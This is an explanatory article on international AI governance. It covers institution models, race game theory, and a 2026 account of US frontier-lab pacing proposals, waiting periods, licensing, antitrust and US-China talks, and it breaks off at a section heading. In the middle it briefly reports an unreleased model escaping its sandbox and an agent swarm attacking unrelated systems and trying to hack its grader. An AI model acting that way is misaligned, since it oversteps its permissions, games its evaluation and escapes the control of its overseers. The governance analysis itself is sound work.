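# International cooperation models for AI governance, from national coordination to a global regulator

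## Levels of cooperation and the kinds of institution proposed

International governance of artificial intelligence means the rules, agreements and organisations through which governments deal with AI across borders. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A few companies build these systems, nearly all of them in the United States and China, but the systems can cause harm in any country. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) describes a person in one country who misuses a model built in another to attack a third. National law has trouble dealing with such cases, and proposals for international bodies multiplied in 2023. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 of them.

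Much of the urgency comes from rivalry between the United States and China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They warn that if countries race for it, the rival may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of AI. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If they are right, the United States could still avoid provoking a full race.

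### Three levels of cooperation

Proposals differ most visibly in how many parties have to cooperate. At the national level, companies and authorities inside one country coordinate, either voluntarily or because the law requires it, while competition with other countries continues. At the group level, several countries pool money, researchers and compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI) and compete together against those outside the group. At the global level, an arrangement covers every country able to build frontier AI, and competition to build it stops, either because nobody may build beyond some limit or because one shared organisation does all the building.

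Not all real plans fit a single level of cooperation. Governments can agree to cooperate on safety but keep their own AI industries, whose companies compete for customers. An international regulator can cover the whole world and still let firms race each other within its rules.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that the lower levels of cooperation break down under pressure. In their view, voluntary standards fail once the reward for taking a risk outweighs peers' disapproval. National standards work better for governing how companies deploy AI, but they weaken when governments fear falling behind.

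At the level of states, the same authors find no clear historical example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The only multilateral option with a strong precedent is non-proliferation, in which states stop a technology from spreading and agree on norms for its use. An international monopoly, with one organisation in control of the most advanced AI, would need less invasive monitoring than a system of limits but might reduce national sovereignty. Monitoring would presumably be less invasive because inspectors would only have to find forbidden projects, not judge what permitted ones were doing. The authors also list hegemony, where one country ends the race without cooperation by getting so far ahead that nobody can compete. They think it is too soon to say whether non-proliferation, verification or monopoly is most feasible.

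### What an institution does

Proposed institutions differ in how many countries take part and in what work they do. An institution may build AI, regulate the AI that others build, verify that parties are keeping an agreement, assess the science, or share the benefits. Most of this work can happen at any level of cooperation. Verification, for example, can mean a national auditor visiting a company or foreign inspectors visiting a data centre. The same countries could found a laboratory to speed up AI development or sign a pact to slow it down.

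Maas and Villalobos sort the proposals by function into seven models. The table gives one existing institution for each model, along with a criticism that Maas and Villalobos either report or raise themselves.

| Model | What the institution does | Existing example | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes what experts agree on | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | AI risks have less settled science behind them than climate change |
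| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Brings governments towards a common position | G7 | Broad groups are slow and may agree on very little |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Standards may lag behind the technology |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Prevents dangerous production or spread | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | States may never agree to such intense oversight |
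| Stabilisation and emergency response | Gives warning and coordinates the response | Financial Stability Board | The response may come too late |
| International joint research | Runs a shared scientific project | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Models may leak |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Gets a technology to those who lack it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Wider access may spread dangerous capabilities |

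Some proposals combine several levels of cooperation or kinds of institution. A joint laboratory with a ban on everyone else's frontier research is both a research project and an enforcement body, and Maas and Villalobos trace that idea to the 1946 Baruch Plan for an international atomic authority. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes four institutions, ranging from domestic regulation to a US-led partnership of allies.

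Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, start from eight functions. Four concern research and its spread: safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries put them into practice, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They group these functions into four possible bodies:

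- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the IPCC does for climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, somewhat as ICAO does for aviation.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced AI and widen access to it, with Gavi as one precedent.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers compute and access to models for safety work, on the pattern of CERN.

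These four bodies cover most of the functions that Maas and Villalobos identify. The Governance Organization would handle both coordination and enforcement. None of the four is dedicated to political norm-setting or emergency response.

In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, Ho (2023) suggests settling which benefits and risks need international management, then which functions those require, and only then which organisations could perform them. Microsoft reached much the same view after a workshop with experts on ICAO, CERN, the IAEA and other bodies. Google DeepMind published Ho's piece, so both recommendations come from companies that such institutions might oversee. The advice still seems sound, because people could argue for years about whether AI is more like aviation or nuclear power.

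The world may also never choose a single institution. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI called for an IAEA for superintelligence. Less than a year later, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for one institutional solution had faded. Carnegie instead expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping arrangements with different members and purposes, and no body in charge of the others. Climate policy already works this way, with a UN convention, the IPCC, several funds, the G20 and networks of cities.

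Carnegie gives three reasons to expect the same for AI: governments need progress on several issues at once, different problems call for different members, and non-binding agreements can start work that treaties would delay for years. The drawback is gaps and duplication that nobody has the authority to fix. A country that dislikes one forum can also turn to another or found a rival.

This has held up well as a forecast but has done little so far as a remedy. Chatham House, a London think tank, finds that no multilateral body has delivered substantial progress on global AI governance and that most lack the means to enforce anything. Adding forums does not change what a state gains by developing AI faster, unless one of them includes the leading states and can check on them.

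### Why restraint is hard

A small game makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose two states are each trying to be first to build a very powerful AI system, and each can go carefully or go fast by skipping safety work. Winning is worth 100. Losing to a rival whose system works is worth 20, because some of the benefits spill over. A disaster is worth 0 to both. A fast state always beats a careful one, and two states at the same speed have even chances. A fast winner causes a disaster 20% of the time and a careful winner never does. On average, each state can then expect:

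| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 16 |
| Fast | 80 | 48 |

Each side does better by going fast, whether its rival is careful (80 against 60) or fast (48 against 16). So both go fast and get 48, although both would prefer the 60 they would get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone doesn't solve it, because either side can still get 80 by breaking the promise while the other keeps it.

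Institutions can change these payoffs in different ways. A rule with a penalty lowers the payoffs in the bottom row. A penalty above 20 makes care the better reply to a careful rival, and one above 32 makes it the better reply to a fast rival too. A court can collect the penalty within one country, but between countries somebody has to be willing and able to impose it.

Inspection changes the payoffs in the two outcomes where one side is fast and the other careful. If inspectors catch a secret sprint early enough for the other side to speed up as well, the cheat's payoff falls from 80 to 48 and the honest side's rises from 16 to 48. Inspectors don't have to catch every sprint, because cheating yields less on average than staying careful once they catch more than five in eight.

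Shared ownership narrows the gap between winning and losing. If the winner has to hand over 25 of its 100, sprinting against a careful rival is worth 80% of 75, or 60, the same as restraint. Any larger share removes the incentive to sprint. Shared ownership has less effect on a state whose rival is already sprinting, because that state still does better by sprinting too unless the split is even.

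A monopoly removes the competition shown in the table. If both states own a single project, each gets 60 from care and 48 from speed, so both prefer care. The game leaves out the value of having AI sooner, so a real monopoly might still accept some risk. The result also depends on no outsider starting a project. When a group of countries merges its laboratories to compete with an outsider, its members no longer compete with each other, but the group still faces the choice in the table against the outsider.

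### Is the AI race really a prisoner's dilemma?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any country that pauses alone loses. This conclusion follows almost directly from the formula's lack of a term for disaster.

Once the possibility of disaster is included, the best strategy depends on how likely disaster is. If the risk in the game above rises from 20% to 50%, sprinting against a careful rival yields only 50, less than the 60 from taking care. Against a sprinting rival, however, sprinting still yields 30 and care only 10. Mutual care and mutual sprinting are now both stable, so cooperation depends on each side trusting the other to be careful.

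Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, get this result and others from a richer model of two states that can race or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and allow the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence to exceed the value of winning. Four kinds of world come out:

- If both states rate that cost high enough, both pause.
- If both rate it low, they race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level.
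- In between lies a world where each would pause if it trusted the other to do so.
- There is also a lopsided world in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it.

They acknowledge that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they think it is growing as people take the risk more seriously.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern for two profit-maximising firms that can adjust their speed at any moment. In their model, safety improves at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. They compare two simple strategies, racing and pacing. Only racing is an equilibrium when risk is low, both are when risk is intermediate, and only pacing is when risk is high. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

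When the risk is low, there may be no dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each per round, while two safe players earn 1 each. Mutual safety gives the higher total only when the maximum risk that players can build up over the whole race exceeds about 13%. A government that believes the danger is below some such level wants the race, which is a good argument for taking scientific assessment seriously.

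### How many competitors, and what they know

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which examines how the danger changes with the number of teams and what they know. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between teams. At an enmity of 1, losing is therefore as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

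When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety slightly gains a slightly better chance of winning, and the size of that gain does not depend on the number of rivals. Cutting safety also raises the chance of disaster if the team wins, but each team wins less often when there are more teams, so this risk deters it less in a crowded race. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own safety level, safety equals µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1.

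With µ at 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity raise the risk, which favours mergers and joint projects. An exception arises when teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough. Adding teams then lowers the risk, because a weak and desperate team is less likely to win. With µ (the importance of skill) at 10 and enmity at 1, the risk is about 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

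The last column shows, surprisingly, that knowledge raises the danger, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. This result would count against openness between rivals, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part, so that a small lead improves a state's chances without guaranteeing victory. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. The exception is races where small leads are close to decisive.

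Armstrong and colleagues also do not consider agreements that either side could break. Secrecy undermines such agreements. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that verification and enforcement make effective cooperation more likely. The 2013 result is a reason to be careful about which details rivals learn, but it does not justify doing without inspectors.

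### What to ask of a proposal

Maas and Villalobos complain that most proposals for AI institutions are vague about how the institutions would work. A reader can find most of the missing details by asking six questions.

- Who are the members? Ho and colleagues note that a small club of like-minded countries decides faster but may find it harder to enlist others later.
- How do they vote? A rule of consensus gives every member a veto, while majority voting means that a powerful state can lose.
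- Who pays, and does paying more buy more say?
- What can the institution enforce? The weakest systems rely on countries reporting on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement. The most intrusive would send inspectors into large data centres.
- How does it treat outsiders? Countries can refuse flights from places without ICAO certification, and Ho and colleagues suggest that they could restrict AI imports in the same way. Members could also reserve access to advanced AI or compute for those who join.
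- What happens to competition? A plan may end the race or slow it, or it may replace a race among companies with one between blocs.

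## Coordination inside one country

Between September and December 2026, the companies building the most capable American AI systems tried to slow down together. No law required them to, and they kept competing with each other and with China.

Pressure on frontier AI companies began with their own employees, who published *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, a statement with 1,386 signatures. They warned that AI able to automate AI research could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing this work.

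Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised at a staff meeting the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies.

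### Amodei's case for pacing

The public proposal came the next day from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He writes that this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

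He uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to align them (make them behave as people intend) and safeguard them, while outsiders check that they have done so. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

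His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did.

Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that frontier AI runs on, had already disagreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

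On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the meeting. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Even then, it would mostly require companies to check their work rather than do less of it.

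### Anthropic's delay and its proposals for a law

On 30 November, Amodei went further and announced that Anthropic would start pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model in January instead of November. The delay is at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if safety work has not gone well enough by then, according to ABC News (*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Amodei still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

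Anthropic is using the time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company has moved more than 100 technical employees off the teams that advance capabilities. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into making future models more capable.

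Amodei wants Congress to turn such steps into law for every frontier company. He proposes five elements:

- Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or third parties they license, test frontier models.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, keeps a much more capable new model out of capabilities research.
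- The government blocks the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching progress on safety and security.

Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*) quotes Anthropic's CEO as wanting federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could set stricter rules. Companies would also remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the new law.

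The waiting period is the most original of the five because it applies inside the company. A rule on public release does not cover a model that its developer never releases but uses to develop its successor.

### OpenAI's limits relative to people

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They start from the idea that AI should give people more power over their lives, and take this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it outstrips people.

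*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two proposed principles. First, there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more able. Second, a company should pass each capability threshold only after showing that it has sufficient safeguards. The suggested first threshold is tied to whether people can still monitor what models do.

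They favour measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a model that always gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2. (When the probabilities vary, perplexity is 1 divided by their geometric mean.) A limit on capability would therefore set a minimum perplexity for all models.

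*Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published its own perplexity scores and that Anthropic shared relative figures for its models on 4 December. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that changes smoothly as models improve. But to make scores comparable, companies would have to use the same test text, keep it out of everyone's training data, and either split it into units in the same way or adjust for the difference. Perplexity also misses much of what a model learns after pretraining, such as how to carry out long tasks. It doesn't compare models with people either, so someone would still have to decide which score means a model is too far ahead of people.

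Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes what binds OpenAI today, but it is a little harsh on the idea, because a threshold could work once somebody sets a number and has the power to enforce it. Amodei's fifth element leaves out the same details, except that he names the government as the enforcer.

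### What holds the companies to their promises

No company can yet force another to keep its commitments. The heads of four companies publicly agreed with an essay, but none has announced a shared schedule or a penalty. Anthropic can shorten its delay and OpenAI can drop its limits, though doing so would cause them some embarrassment.

Embedded evaluators are the nearest thing to a check, and Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. They would confirm that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models.

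Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

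These terms have already made some useful information public. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reports. Rivals and governments would struggle to work that out from public releases.

Still, bank supervisors have the backing of a regulator that can fine or close a bank. METR can publish what it finds, but it has access only as long as the company keeps inviting it, which is why Amodei wants the law to require access everywhere.

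### How much time one company can buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). That is one day for every two or three weeks of delay.

The model behind the estimate simulates a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, and faster research produces better AI. The delay does little to interrupt this loop, because Anthropic's staff keep doing research with the models they have and can use what they learn before January in the new training run. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

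Waiting periods have a larger effect because they delay the use of the newest model to develop the next one. The table combines the project's median estimates with those from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the same group's forecasting model. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
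|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The figures are very uncertain and assume that companies keep up the waiting period throughout the takeoff, the phase when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Gould and Bostock explain that the gains stay small because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back.

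A 60-day wait therefore gains about twice that much time. At that rate, gaining even one year of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for would take a waiting period of nearly six months. Häggström (2026), a critic who wants development to stop altogether, writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day offer is so inadequate that he is almost speechless.

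Besides the days of delay, Anthropic gets the safety work of its reassigned staff, and a company that has practised a short wait may find a long one easier. But a company can delay the next dangerous capability by no more than its lead over its nearest rival. If it leads by one month and stops all work for six weeks, the rival reaches the capability first and the delay is only one month. A company in second place cannot delay the capability at all. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

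He answers that one company's restraint spreads to others, which he calls a "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, he argues, some recruits choose the company because of it, and he asks them to tell the employers they turned down why they did so. Other companies then take an interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this happens but adds that Anthropic also pushes everyone else to build faster by staying at the frontier to lead by example.

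The argument from recruitment seems strongest for practices that put a company at little competitive disadvantage. A rival can publish a safety report to please applicants and lose very little, but waiting six months could lose it the market. But investors didn't punish Anthropic for a short delay. Its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though a single day's price is weak evidence.

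### A licensing regime

A law can bind the companies that would otherwise overtake a careful competitor. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how a government could build a regulatory regime in four phases. The rules would apply to training runs above a compute threshold, which he puts at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and expects to rise over time. Governments use compute because they can know it before training, while they often learn what a model can do only after training.

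**Risk assessment before training.** Companies first notify the government of planned training runs. Later they submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, much as nuclear power plant operators do. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run before it starts.

**Security.** Companies report how they protect training and model weights, and the requirements tighten as models become more dangerous. Belfield uses a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. The third level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and the fifth is needed to stop a leading state. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no company had reached the third level.

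**Data-centre audits.** Auditors look for secret training runs in anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. In one version, they send a cryptographic puzzle to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns that the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Inspectors could later visit in person.

**Release approval.** Independent bodies test a finished model, and a regulator decides whether the company may release it. If the tests don't show that the model is acceptably safe, the regulator can demand more testing, more training or stronger safeguards.

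The regime would enforce oversight by barring any company that refused it from accumulating enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. This would work much better than a fine, which a company might simply pay if it expected a large enough reward.

Belfield's scheme depends on compute remaining the main source of progress. He concedes that it would make less sense if better algorithms let companies do more with fewer chips, or if companies could spread training across many sites. AI that improves algorithms makes the first possibility more likely. His fourth phase also comes too late for the danger that worries Amodei most, since a company can use a model in its own research before anyone approves its release. Amodei's waiting period would address this danger, and Belfield's chip audits would help catch anyone who violated it.

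Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies may spend on AI research than make each step conditional on evidence of safety, as Amodei's fifth element and OpenAI's second principle do. He accepts that a government should be able to block a model, but he expects the judgements to be disputed because the science of assessing risk is immature. Inspectors can check a cap by counting chips, whereas two competent experts may disagree about the same safety case.

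American law is still far from any of this. The American part of Belfield's starting point relied on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei was arguing that Trump's own order on AI should go further and make testing mandatory for several severe risks. But the government can intervene without a licensing law. Parekh writes that it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days that month and then restricted access to OpenAI's. A licensing law would at least replace such interventions with a known procedure.

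Congress is considering several AI bills. Anthropic had also been circulating a draft bill, which leaked in October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that passage.

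In his November essay, Amodei asks for more on all three points: licensed testers, a government that can block models through an administrative process, and freedom for states to be stricter. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also backs three bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, as ways of holding China back. Lotz notes that power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. The five elements are still a proposal.

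### A single national project

The United States could go further than licensing and put all frontier development into one government project, as it did with the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. In 2024, a congressional commission called for a similar programme to acquire AGI, chiefly to beat China. There is also a safety argument for a single project.

A single project would have no American rivals, so it could delay a training run for a year without losing customers. Its managers could share safety findings with every researcher in the country who needed them, and the government could keep model weights at a few guarded sites. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, fewer teams usually means less risk, and a team with no rivals has no reason to cut corners on safety.

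The cost of frontier training is a weaker argument for coordination than it used to be. Belfield expected training to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states. But Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November share offering, so private investors can evidently still fund it.

People fear that whoever directs a national project would control the most capable AI in the country. At present, a worried researcher can leave for a competitor, customers can switch, and a regulator is independent of the companies it regulates. A national project would remove the first two protections and weaken the third, since the government would be inspecting itself. Altman and Brockman count protection against concentrated power among the benefits of competition, and their point holds even though they run a company that a national project would absorb.

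Secrecy makes oversight harder. Harry Truman learned the full details of the Manhattan Project only after he became president, though he had been vice-president for nearly three months. An AI project with the same secrecy could hardly let outside evaluators publish what they found. Congress and the courts could appoint overseers with security clearances, but the public would have to trust their conclusions.

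A national project might also alarm other countries. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China has not yet decided to race, an American project run by the military would give it a reason to start. Belfield expects a project shared with allies to be more legitimate and less adversarial than a purely national one.

Licensing looks like the better first choice because it can slow every American company without giving anyone sole control of the technology. A national project has the clearest advantage if theft of model weights is the main danger and companies cannot prevent it.

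### Competition law

American companies that agree to slow AI development may violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can still decide by itself to slow down, including in response to a rival's slowdown.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay. They argue that the companies' public statements that day amounted to an agreement to slow progress, and that this makes a paid subscription worth less. They hope to represent subscribers nationwide. Huamani reports that they object only to "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down on its own.

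The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because praising a rival's essay is not a commitment. An actual joint limit would be more vulnerable to an antitrust challenge. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe structures. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was the hazard. An agreement to delay better AI because racing is dangerous seems to rest on a similar argument.

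Less ambitious cooperation carries less antitrust risk, and companies can usually share safety research or develop technical standards together. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Agreements to slow the rollout of new capabilities are a harder case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of contributors whether such agreements count as ordinary safety cooperation or need special protection.

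Amodei recognised the problem in September and asked the government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration believes large companies want to keep smaller ones out. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies are sincere when they ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

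The officials have a point about a broad exemption. Companies allowed to agree on how fast to improve their products could use the same meetings to protect their profits, and outsiders would have trouble telling which they were doing. But a company could sincerely ask for both regulation and an exemption, since it could reasonably want the exemption as a stopgap until Congress acts.

Legislation would avoid most of the difficulty, because a company that waits 90 days when the law requires it has made no agreement with its rivals. Until such a law exists, competition law leaves companies free to restrain themselves individually, but that kind of restraint gains the least time.

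### Competitors abroad

A country faces the same limit as a single company. If every American company stopped, the world's frontier would stand still only until a foreign company caught up. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the gap may be smaller. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the best downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, though American companies have stronger unreleased models.

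Whether a few months are enough depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a year or two would help a great deal. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Under his plan, if China were determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race.

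Amodei would rather extend America's lead by keeping advanced chips from China. That could give American companies more time to be careful, but it also gives China less reason to cooperate with them. The lead helps safety only if the companies use it to be more careful.

Domestic rules can still be worth having when they gain little time by themselves, because an international agreement would need them. A government cannot credibly promise other countries that it will limit training runs if it cannot find and stop them at home. Belfield therefore treats domestic regimes as the base that an international agency would later harmonise and monitor. OpenAI's September proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, also links national standards to international ones.

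Tools such as data-centre audits, which can show the US government what American companies are training, could with changes show another government too. China would not simply trust evaluators invited by Anthropic or inspectors who answered to the US government. It would want its own access or a third party that both sides accepted, and the two governments would have to negotiate the terms.

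## Talks and agreements between governments that keep their own AI industries

The United States and China began regular talks on AI in 2026, while each continued to back its own companies against the other's. Their written agreement does not mention inspectors or limits on training. Other governments have made similar arrangements that let every country keep its own AI developers and remain free to develop AI. The table lists the main ones.

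| Arrangement | Members | Written basis | What members agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | United States and China | Near-identical paragraphs, one from each government | Exchange views on risks and benefits; set up a channel for AI incidents |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | All 193 UN members | General Assembly resolution | Receive a yearly scientific report and discuss AI governance |
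| Network of national AI safety institutes (2024) | Nine countries and the European Union at its founding | Mission statement | Compare testing methods and run joint tests |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (November 2026) | Six countries and ten companies | Public declaration | Accept outside testing "where appropriate"; share alerts about serious incidents |

None of the four includes a penalty. If a government breaks its word, the others can complain, stay away from the next meeting or retaliate over something else, such as trade.

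The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, for signature in 2024. Its parties must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but they may exempt national security. The treaty does not limit how capable an AI system can be.

### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

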